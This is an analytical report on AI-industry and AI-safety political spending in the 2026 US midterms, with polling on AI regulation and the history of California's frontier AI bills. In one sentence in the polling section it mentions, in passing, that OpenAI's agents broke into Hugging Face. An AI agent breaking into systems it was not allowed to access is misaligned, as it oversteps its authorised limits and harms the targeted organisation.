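Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles Federal Election Commission filings, shows that the super PAC Leading the Future had raised $75.54 million by March 31, 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. By October 14 the total was $75.98 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), so the main committee raised less than half a million dollars in those six months before the election.

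Leading the Future leaves election ads to two groups it funds, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. According to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), the Democratic arm had raised $25.03 million by October 14, nearly all of it from Leading the Future. Ron Conway gave it another $500,000. By December 1 it had reported $18.79 million in independent expenditures, which are ads and mailings for or against a candidate made without the involvement of the candidate's campaign. It spent $8.16 million of that opposing Alex Bores and about $10.6 million supporting 16 other Democrats.

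Public First, which Brad Carson founded with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, has a similar structure. Its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, had raised $20.74 million by September 30, Transformer reports. About $15.4 million of that came from Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. The network's bipartisan super PAC discloses its donors. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and several other people at Anthropic gave between $250,000 and $1 million, according to Transformer.

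Citation Needed, a tracker of money in politics, calls Anthropic the network's chief funder, but that may overstate its share. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group claimed that total in June, when Anthropic had given $20 million. If the claim is accurate, Anthropic's share was a quarter then and about 40 percent after its July gift. Most of the other donors are unknown.

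Two smaller groups attack the industry's political allies. Guardrails Alliance, which Shaunna Thomas founded in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future, campaigns to make AI companies' money a political liability. The group's donors include AI-industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, according to Gage, whose Higher Ground Institute is a progressive organization. The teachers' union has also taken money from AI companies for its training academy. Tomorrow Together is led by Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. In October it announced $2.5 million in ads against Republican senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to Gold (2026), in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*.

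### Why the published totals conflict

Totals for AI-industry and safety money differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things. Transformer and Libnanews use the filings. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* also give the networks' own claims, which can include pledges and nonprofit spending. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) counts the donors' gifts to other political causes, mostly Republican ones. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts the two main networks' spending on the Bores race, while Fortune (2026) seems to include their allies' spending.

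| | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz | $50 million to Leading the Future, by March 31 (Transformer) | $116 million to all causes, November (Miller and colleagues) |
| Gifts from the Brockmans | $25 million to Leading the Future, by March 31 (Transformer) | $50 million to all causes, November (Miller and colleagues) |
| Leading the Future's funds | $75.98 million, by October 14 (Libnanews) | More than $140 million with affiliates, April (Axios) |
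| AI money in the Bores race | $21.3 million, October (Sledge) | $27 million, June (Fortune) |
| Help for Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican | $2.51 million from one committee, by December 1 (Transformer) | $4.8 million, November (Miller and colleagues) |

The largest unexplained gap is in Public First's spending. The group says it put more than $63 million into the midterms. Its Democratic arm reported $18.49 million in independent expenditures by December 1, and the entries for its Republican arm in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* add up to about $7.9 million. Some of the remaining roughly $37 million may have paid for staff or the nonprofit's issue ads, but the $63 million figure is hard to check.

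Adding up the committees' spending can also count the same dollars twice. Leading the Future had paid out $52.16 million by October 14, but $47 million of that went to other committees, which then spent it. The donor figures stop in September or October, and committees had until December 3 to report what they raised in the campaign's last weeks.

Even with these problems, the filings indicate that industry's side was outspent. By Gage's count from Transformer's data, super PACs that wanted stricter AI rules had spent $44.4 million as of November 6, compared with $27.9 million for those that wanted lighter rules. Part of the $44.4 million came from Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which mostly attacked Republicans.

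### The races between Democrats

Bores, who co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for an open House seat in the middle of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the June primary would almost certainly take the seat. Leading the Future made him its first target. An early ad warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules," according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

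His side had far more AI money than the side opposing him. Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million for him, nearly twice what Think Big spent against him. Allied groups, including one started by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, brought the total on his side to about $19 million, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which summarizes a Politico investigation. His defeat is still often described as a victory for industry money, and Miller and colleagues write that "Big Tech's coffers" buried him.

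According to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting the winner, Micah Lasher, and Governor Hochul and the retiring incumbent, Jerry Nadler, endorsed him. Bloomberg's money and Think Big's together made outside spending on the two sides about equal. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher led Bores 39.1 percent to 35 percent. The attacks on Bores might explain the four-point gap, but so might Lasher's endorsements. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

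In North Carolina's March primary, safety money backed an incumbent against a progressive challenger. Jobs and Democracy spent $1.62 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democratic AI commission, against Nida Allam. Think Big reported no spending on either candidate. Foushee won, but accounts of the margin conflict. Miller and colleagues write that she "sailed" to victory, while NDTV Profit calls the win narrow. If it was narrow, the safety money may have saved her seat.

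Scott Wiener won California's 11th district, in San Francisco, in November. NDTV Profit counts him among the new members elected with Public First's help, but Jobs and Democracy's list of spending, as of December 1, doesn't include him. Any help probably came through another part of the network or took another form. His years as the city's state senator are a simpler explanation for his win. Think Big reported no spending against him, although he had written California's frontier safety bills.

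The fourth race was in Los Angeles, where Representative Jimmy Gomez lost California's 34th district. California sends the top two primary finishers to the general election whatever their party, so two Democrats can face each other in November. Guardrails Alliance opposed Gomez, the only Democrat among its five general-election targets. Gage reports the result but not how much the group spent, and without that figure there's no way to judge how much it contributed to his defeat.

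### Whether safety money is also industry money

Foushee's race shows why some progressives distrust the safety network. Two months before the primary, 12 groups complained to Hakeem Jeffries that she and the commission's other leaders were too close to technology companies. Then a network that had received money from Anthropic helped her defeat a progressive.

The complaint goes beyond one race. Critics cited by Citation Needed suggest that Anthropic is promoting policies that would help its own business. Audits, for example, take a larger share of revenue from a smaller rival than from Anthropic. Molly White, the researcher who runs Citation Needed, told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies were also planning to go public, and a company may want investors to see it as the responsible one.

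Both the safety and industry networks have also been accused of secrecy. Public First Action wants AI companies to disclose more, yet it had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs when Transformer published *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Jobs and Democracy alone has since received nearly three times that. In May the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission, both part of the industry's network, had sent more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware companies. The group said this concealed who was making the ads, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

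Anthropic defends its gifts by saying that it could not "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily, and it says the gifts may not be used on elections. That condition separates the company from the campaigns less than it might seem to, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's research and lobbying, the nonprofit can send other donors' money to its super PACs.

A better reply is that the rules Public First wants would bind Anthropic. Illinois's audit law covers the company, and it would probably fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The network's known donors also include employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who have no obvious reason to help a competitor. Guardrails Alliance takes money from AI workers too, so a progressive who rejected all money earned in the industry would have to reject it.

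Still, a network whose largest known donor builds frontier models has a reason to prefer candidates who want those models tested over candidates who want development to stop. Abdul El-Sayed, who called for a halt to frontier research, does not appear on Jobs and Democracy's list. Alliance for a Better Future, an industry-friendly group, spent about $1 million supporting his Republican opponent in Michigan, Mike Rogers, according to Gage. El-Sayed's absence from the list is only weak support for the complaint, because he called for the halt in September, after the network had cut back its spending on candidates.

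### Whether money buys positions

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a super PAC's spending can decide whether a new member supports a bill that the PAC's donors oppose. It counts more than $180 million in contributions to industry-affiliated political groups from AI companies (including Anthropic), executives and investors. This is plausible, since a member who expects help in the next campaign has a reason to avoid offending the people who pay for it.

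But donors also choose candidates who already agree with them or who would win anyway. In Texas, American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, Republicans whose March primaries "were never close," according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. By the summer, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and two had not yet faced voters, according to an article that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reposted. The only one to lose was Jesse Jackson Jr., the Democrat Think Big spent the most on. A group that backs likely winners will have an impressive record and many grateful members of Congress even if it doesn't change anyone's vote.

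The 16 Democrats Think Big has backed differ on AI policy. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, emphasizes innovation and competitiveness, as the network does. Ben McAdams of Utah received $1.13 million and wants "federal guardrails." Yvette Clarke of New York has repeatedly sponsored a bill to make companies assess their automated decision systems for bias, which is not a typical industry priority. The network also spent more than $2 million supporting Republican Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

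The ads probably created few obligations either, since many of them weren't about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One Think Big ad praised McAdams for fighting "MAGA," Trump's movement, while an ad for Gober called him a "MAGA warrior." Voters who liked these ads weren't endorsing a position on AI that either man would have to honor.

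The best evidence that money bought a position would be a Democrat who turned against safety rules after receiving it. The prominent Democrats who changed their positions in 2026, such as Ro Khanna, Ted Lieu and Gavin Newsom, moved toward stricter rules. But none of them was on Think Big's list, so their shifts don't show how its candidates will behave. The first recorded votes on a frontier bill will be a better test, particularly if the 16 candidates on the list vote differently from other Democrats with similar districts and past records.

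Lobbying may matter more than campaign money for the details of a bill, because a lobbyist can ask for a change to one definition that few voters will ever hear about. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to the campaign-finance group Issue One, cited by Michigan Public. That is nearly three times what Think Big spent on all its races, although the four companies also lobby on taxes, trade and other issues. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to a Guardrails opinion article in Common Dreams.

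### Whether money deters bills

White thinks the main purpose of the attack on Bores was to warn other politicians. One new member of the House has little influence over AI law, but every legislator considering a strict bill could see what had happened to Bores. This is hard to test because a legislator frightened off a bill has no reason to say so.

Politicians who wanted strict rules did not visibly retreat after Bores lost on June 23. In July, JB Pritzker signed Illinois's audit law, Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act and Lieu cosponsored a bill requiring shutdown mechanisms. Of the three legislators who wrote major state AI laws and ran for Congress, Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado won, though Rutinel's race was much harder. Jobs and Democracy spent $599,445 against his Republican opponent, Gabe Evans.

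Hochul is a more plausible case of deterrence. In December 2025, four months after the super PAC Leading the Future started, she insisted on weakening the RAISE Act. The super PAC had $39.3 million in cash at the end of that month, according to its filing with the election commission (Leading the Future (2026)). Because Hochul faced re-election the next year, she had a reason to avoid a fight with a group that rich. But nothing ties her decision to the super PAC. Companies were also lobbying her directly, and she gave a different reason for the changes.

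NDTV Profit points out that opponents of a federal law also have an easier task than its supporters, because they need to win at only one stage. Leading the Future could settle for delaying or weakening a bill. Its main committee had $23.82 million on October 14, enough for nearly three more campaigns like the one against Bores. Members would not know in advance which few of them would face one.

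Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members will fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI money. In November, the Democratic National Committee presented a rule requiring presidential candidates who want to join its 2028 debates to promise to denounce ads that super PACs or political nonprofits run for them or against their rivals. The rule can't stop the ads, and it doesn't cover policy ads that name no candidate, according to Libnanews.

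### Whether money backfires

The New York race hurt Leading the Future, even though its target, Bores, lost. Michigan Public reported before the vote that the spending seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned gift of another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit, and in October Conway said he would not give again. Public First Action's organizers told Axios that anger at the attacks on pro-regulation candidates had helped their fundraising. They have an interest in saying so, but public records show that the industry network's receipts were nearly flat after March.

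It is unclear whether the attacks gained Bores votes. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that in March each side had a poll suggesting its own spending was working. Public First's poll put Bores at 20 percent, one point ahead of Lasher. He finished with about 35 percent, so his support grew while the attacks ran, but Lasher's grew more.

Both networks spent little in the general election. Sledge reports that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. HR NEWS, drawing on the same analysis, reports that 31 percent of Leading the Future's $7.4 million in general-election spending went to competitive races. These figures are compatible because the 5 percent is a share of all direct spending, including the much larger sums spent on primaries.

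Counts of wins and losses also depend on which races they include. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races uncalled, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Gage writes that the industry network lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. Her count leaves out Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who won a hard race in Florida, because the network had spent on him in the primary.

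The AI super PACs' most striking defeat was in South Carolina, where Graham lost a Senate seat in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had mocked her as "Data Center Darline." Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans with AI super PAC support also lost. But the industry's money reached Graham only in the last weeks, because her seat already looked vulnerable, so the money is unlikely to have caused her weakness.

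Gage credits Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together with defeating all 11 of their general-election targets, though she cautions that most were Republicans in a wave year. Both groups targeted Husted, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had an 80 percent chance of losing without any AI money, the chance of all nine losing would have been about 13 percent. The real chance was probably higher, because a national wave tends to defeat vulnerable candidates together. The groups also chose their targets, and a group that wants a reputation for winning has a strong reason to pick incumbents who are already in trouble.

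Public First's Democrats won in the general election and its Republicans mostly lost, so party mattered even among candidates backed by the same network. Its Republican arm spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, who lost to Moskowitz. Moskowitz had the industry network's support, as did Panetta and McAdams, who also won, so voters did not consistently punish Democrats for that support.

Gomez's defeat is harder to attribute to the wave, because he was a Democratic incumbent and the swing was against Republicans. But Think Big did not support him, so his loss is not evidence that the network's help hurts Democrats.

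## What Democratic voters want and how far party leaders follow them

The super PACs did not make voters like AI. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans said AI was bad for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Most Democrats also said AI was bad for them personally, while most Republicans said it was good for them.

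A single poll can't show whether Democratic leaders lag behind their voters on AI, as advocates of stricter rules often say, because voters can support a law without caring much whether it passes.

### What voters support

Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI in a Reuters/Ipsos survey. These percentages don't show which danger people had in mind. The survey ended on October 5, 2026, and reached 4,506 adults online, including 3,526 registered voters, with a margin of error of 2 points, according to United Daily News of Taiwan.

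In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 1,228 people on a plan to make companies follow safety and security standards and get a government board's approval before releasing an advanced model. Seventy-three percent supported the plan, 7 percent preferred to regulate only the people who use AI, and the rest were unsure, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. The poll did not offer the option of requiring companies to publish safety plans, as California now does. The results suggest that people prefer licensing to no rules for developers, but they don't show whether people prefer it to disclosure.

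In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Support might fall if voters thought using the switch would shut down services they depend on.

Other pollsters asked about the speed of AI development, priorities and data centers. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,002 registered voters. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults. The table starts with the questions on which the parties differ least.

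| Position | Source and date of poll | Democrats | Republicans | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require a government board's approval before release | Transformer, January 2025 | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Put the public interest ahead of promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| See a high risk that AI will lead to human extinction | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
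| Regulate AI more strictly | Reuters, October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Think AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Oppose data centers in their own community | Talking Points Memo, August 2026 | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| Limit data-center construction | United Daily News, October 2026 | 69% | 43% | 26 |
| See a high risk that AI will increase economic inequality | The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 66% | 36% | 30 |

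Democratic and Republican voters are closest on frontier safety and furthest apart on inequality and data centers. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an important government priority, with similar shares in both parties. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Republicans care more about competing with China and Democrats more about the environment. Six in ten Democrats in the Fox News poll wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

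This helps explain why Democratic campaigns talked so much about data centers. Attacking data centers pleased most Democrats and a large share of Republicans, and Trump had taken the unpopular side. By contrast, a Republican could agree that humans should control AI without offending anybody. *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* (Walters, 2026) reports that Democrats spent more than $100 million on ads accusing Republicans of being too accommodating to AI companies.

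The most widespread worry about AI is its effect on jobs. In the October Reuters poll, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60 percent who said that of illegal immigration. Pollsters pay much less attention to discrimination by algorithms, the older concern of civil-rights groups. The most closely related result is on inequality, where the difference between the parties is largest.

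### Fear of extinction and support for a slowdown

The share of voters who fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the Reuters poll, 62 percent said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, but only 33 percent of adults in the ABC poll saw a high risk of extinction. Someone who thinks a disaster is possible but unlikely would say yes to the first question and no to the second.

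The 62 percent is about the same as in August 2025, even though OpenAI's agents had since broken into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. But in the same two polls, the share of voters who said the government should not use AI to choose military targets rose from 49 to 57 percent, according to United Daily News. Democratic politicians were probably responding to events and to each other when they expressed alarm in September 2026, because voters were already worried.

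Three-quarters of Democrats think AI is developing too quickly, but fewer want to stop it. Even when the January 2025 poll made people choose between banning the development of more powerful AI and having no regulation at all, only 47 percent of Democrats chose the ban. The possible presidential candidates who avoided endorsing a halt in August 2026 were therefore closer to their voters' views than the AP-NORC figure suggests.

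A slowdown is more popular than a ban. In December 2025, eight in ten voters wanted careful development and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. This is fairly strong evidence because the question included the main argument against caution. In December 2026, Transformer published a poll headlined "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown" as part of its series on the 2028 election. A president could do so by supporting longer safety tests, a treaty with China or the Sanders-Casar bill, and those would have very different effects.

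Voters are less sure who should oversee AI. In the December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent chose state governments and 24 percent chose Congress. That seems to conflict with Lori Trahan's claim that Americans are done letting companies grade their own homework. But Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that only 8 percent of Democrats trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety" in a poll of 2,257 likely voters conducted the same month for the advocacy group Demand Progress. Some people evidently think companies are responsible for making their products safe but doubt they will do it, and an outside audit would suit them.

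### A major factor, but rarely the top issue

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Most other accounts of the poll say the question covered AI and data centers together. If so, we can't tell from the combined 56 percent how many voters were thinking of frontier models.

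In October, The New York Times and Siena University asked voters to name the single most important issue in deciding their vote for Congress. Fewer than 1 percent named AI and data centers, according to the libertarian Cato Institute (2026). Blaze Media (2026) reports that Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress noted that the topic ranked 19th among the issues.

The two results are compatible because NBC let voters call several issues crucial, while the Times and Siena asked for only one. A voter could tell NBC that the cost of living, corruption and a data center near her home were all crucial, then tell the Times that her top issue was the cost of living. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* reports a similar poll by CNN, in which 62 percent of people who voted for Democratic House candidates called corruption crucial and 59 percent said the same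 about the cost of living. Those shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some voters must have chosen both.

A question that allows only one answer also understates issues that matter. Few people would call a war a minor issue, yet in November only 4 percent of voters named the conflict with Iran as the main reason for their vote, compared with 23 percent for inflation and the cost of living, according to Stagwell's *November Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026). Some worry about AI may also be counted under other issues, since a voter who blames a data center for her electric bill may answer "prices."

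NBC's 56 percent probably overstates how much AI changed votes. Data centers were central to the Senate race in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted for supporting tax breaks for them. Yet the Cato Institute reports that 55 percent of voters there called AI crucial or major to their vote, slightly below the national figure, compared with 53 percent in Mississippi. If the question measured what decided people's votes, Ohio's figure should have been clearly above the national one. Many voters may have been expressing dislike of AI instead.

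CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. This may not be independent confirmation, because one firm, SSRS, polled tens of thousands of voters for several news organizations, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026).

### What the local measures restricted

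In November 2026 voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures in ten states. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Gage. About half of the industry's losses were in Ohio, where Gage counts almost 20 of the measures and the Cato Institute counts 21 that passed. Gage's guide dates from three days after the election, so late results may explain the difference.

Some of the measures were city or county bans, and others were temporary, such as a 180-day moratorium in Maine. Others only changed zoning or required local approval for a new site. Talking Points Memo also includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage system, which is not a data center.

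The 40-to-1 record is also less surprising than it looks, because opponents would win nearly every local vote if about two-thirds of people everywhere opposed a data center in their community, as the August survey suggests. Opponents are also most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they are already well organized.

Trahan cites these results to argue that voters backed rules on AI. Voters did back local control over data centers, but people in the August survey gave mostly local reasons for opposing them. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, and 10 percent utility costs. Thirteen percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

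### Kovacevich's reading of the election

Kovacevich, whose group gets its money from technology companies, offers evidence that Democrats did not win by opposing technology. Besides the 19th-place ranking, Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, cites his observations that Democrats running for governor did better if they didn't support data-center bans and that almost all the Democrats he calls "pro-innovation" won.

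The comparison between governors is weak unless it accounts for where they ran. The winning Democrats who supported some form of moratorium included Amy Acton in Ohio, Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Jocelyn Benson in Michigan, according to *Big Tech goes down with GOP* by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues. Gina Hinojosa, who also wanted one, won in Texas. Trump carried all four states in 2024. Democrats in friendlier states would usually win by more whatever they said about data centers, so a fair test would compare each candidate with the party's usual result in that state. The success of pro-innovation Democrats proves little, because most kinds of Democrat won in a wave year.

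Blaze Media adds that exit-poll voters named the economy and democracy as their top concerns and hardly mentioned technology. They had little chance to mention it, as the similar question in CNN's poll let voters choose only from the economy, democracy, crime, foreign policy, health care and immigration.

The best evidence against Kovacevich is the August survey. Among people who opposed data centers, 48 percent planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 percent for a Republican. Opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But some people may have chosen a Democratic candidate first and then adopted that candidate's view of data centers. The exit polls also suggest that the issue moved few Republicans. Most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, according to CBS News, but they still voted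 mainly for Republicans.

Texas is a harder case for Democrats who credit the data center issue for their wins. Governor Greg Abbott had courted the industry, but he announced a halt to new permits before the election and lost anyway. Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only." Voters may have doubted him too, or they may have voted on other issues.

Kovacevich is probably right that data centers did not give Democrats their majorities, though they may have mattered in a close race. His evidence has little bearing on frontier safety rules, because a candidate can want models tested without opposing technology.

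### Whether leaders lag behind their voters

Leaders and voters have disagreed about AI for years. In a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results seemed to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion," according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

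That year Chuck Schumer held nine closed-door AI forums, where senators heard from technology executives. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the report that followed emphasized funding and mentioned data centers once. They blame the secrecy in part for the failure of several AI bills. Public hearings might have built more pressure, but Republicans controlled the House, so the bills would have been hard to pass in any case.

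Party leaders were more cautious about preemption than Democratic voters. In the Demand Progress poll of December 2025, 56 percent of Democrats wanted Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries to stop Republicans from blocking state AI laws. That week Jeffries avoided taking a position and said the matter "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet." Demand Progress campaigns against preemption, so the poll's wording deserves some suspicion. Democrats in Congress had also voted almost unanimously that summer against the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which is better evidence of the party's position than Jeffries's reluctance to take one.

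The gap between Democratic voters and party leaders over data centers narrowed a lot in 2026, at least in the states. Josh Shapiro and JB Pritzker changed course before the election, Kathy Hochul paused the largest projects, and several of the new governors campaigned on a pause. Few members of Congress had signed on to the national moratorium bill by the summer. But the 69 percent of Democrats who want to limit construction do not necessarily want a national ban, and a law that made data centers pay for their own power might satisfy many of them.

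On frontier safety, Democratic leaders have changed what they say more than what they have enacted. Less than four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 74 percent of Democrats told the AI Policy Institute that they wanted approval before release, which the bill would not even have required. In November 2026 he published a long report calling for tough oversight, and he has since said he is willing to call a special session, according to Walters. Neither step requires companies to get approval before a release.

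California's governors have a financial reason to hesitate over stricter AI rules that most voters don't have. The state depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and the AI boom has pushed those revenues well above forecasts. Gabe Petek, the legislature's budget analyst, warned in late 2026 that if the boom was a bubble, the state's reserves and borrowing would not cover the shortfall. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will have to balance the state budget while voters ask him for stricter rules.

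Polls on how voters rank issues also help explain the leaders' delay. A Democratic leader who focused on health care and prices in 2025 was ignoring what voters wanted on AI but following their priorities. The gap between leaders and voters is therefore mostly about the content of AI policy. It could close without AI becoming a top issue, since a legislator can vote for a testing bill without making it the center of a campaign.

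Democrats had little advantage over Republicans in public trust on AI by the fall. In the AP-NORC poll, taken about two weeks after many leading Democrats had called for action, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. An NBC poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March had also found little faith in either party, according to The Washington Times (2026).

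## How AI safety groups approached progressives, unions and Democratic leaders

Safety groups lost the fight over SB 1047 in 2024 even though the public seemed to be on their side. After Newsom's veto, Encode, a sponsor of the bill, posted an article on its website by a writer who had studied years of national polling on AI. The polls showed that both Republicans and Democrats worried about AI, favored regulation and did not trust companies to police themselves. The writer blamed the veto on resistance from most of the industry, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

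If that was right, persuading more voters would not have saved the bill. Safety groups tried to write a bill that the industry would fight less hard, and to find allies whom a Democratic governor would be more reluctant to disappoint. They also had to decide what to say in public and whether to work with Republicans.

### A bill that Newsom would sign

Scott Wiener and his sponsors gave up most of the provisions in SB 1047 that the industry had fought. The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

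| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Smaller developers | Covered if one model cost more than $100 million | Spared the heavier duties below $500 million in revenue |
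| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

The biggest loss between SB 1047 and SB 53 was liability. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, regardless of how many people a model hurts.

The compromise hardly changed the legislature's votes. Across both chambers, SB 53 got four fewer yes votes than SB 1047 and ten fewer no votes. Legislators had already passed the stronger bill, so the concessions mainly won Newsom's signature and quieter opposition. Anthropic, which had become more favorable to SB 1047 only after late amendments, endorsed SB 53. Wiener had also modeled SB 53 on an expert report that Newsom commissioned, and a governor will find it hard to veto a bill based on his own experts' advice.

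Encode and Economic Security California Action stayed on as sponsors, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third. No union became a sponsor.

The main downside came in New York, where Governor Hochul used SB 53 as a ready-made substitute for a stricter bill. Ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, Illinois enacted one of the lost provisions, a requirement for annual audits. No state has enacted the lost ban on releasing dangerous models.

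### Partners from outside AI safety

Encode had looked for partners among the harms groups before Wiener wrote either bill. In June 2023 its predecessor, Encode Justice, joined AI policy advocates Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg in writing to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Hickok and Rotenberg recall that the letter welcomed his plan for bipartisan AI legislation but objected to off-the-record briefings for senators and asked him to hear from people harmed by badly designed AI systems.

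People who disagree about extinction risk could easily sign the letter, because it asked for open hearings and let senators choose the subject. Signing required little of them, and it achieved little because Schumer still held nine closed forums.

The campaign for Alex Bores produced a closer alliance. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, praised him as an "AI Safety Champion" when Leading the Future made him its first target. It said his RAISE Act would make companies write safety plans to protect people from AI's deadliest harms, "including dangerous AI chatbots, which are already claiming young people's lives."

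That description won the RAISE Act some supporters it might not otherwise have had, but it was misleading because the bill dealt with mass casualties and very large damage. A parent who supported the bill to protect a child from a chatbot would have needed a different law, such as one that lets families sue.

Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include the American Federation of Teachers, brought union money to the same race. Wimbish reported that its first ad buy was $250,000 for two videos supporting Bores. The group had raised about $5 million by then and hoped for at least $15 million more, according to Blavity. This is the closest any union has come to campaigning for frontier safety rules, although the videos focused on how badly AI billionaires wanted to beat Bores and included little about what his law required.

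Safety groups have also supported unions' demands. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, signed the 2026 workers' letter to Congress. Unions have not campaigned for the FRONTIER Act in return, and they had a good reason not to while the bill would have overridden state laws.

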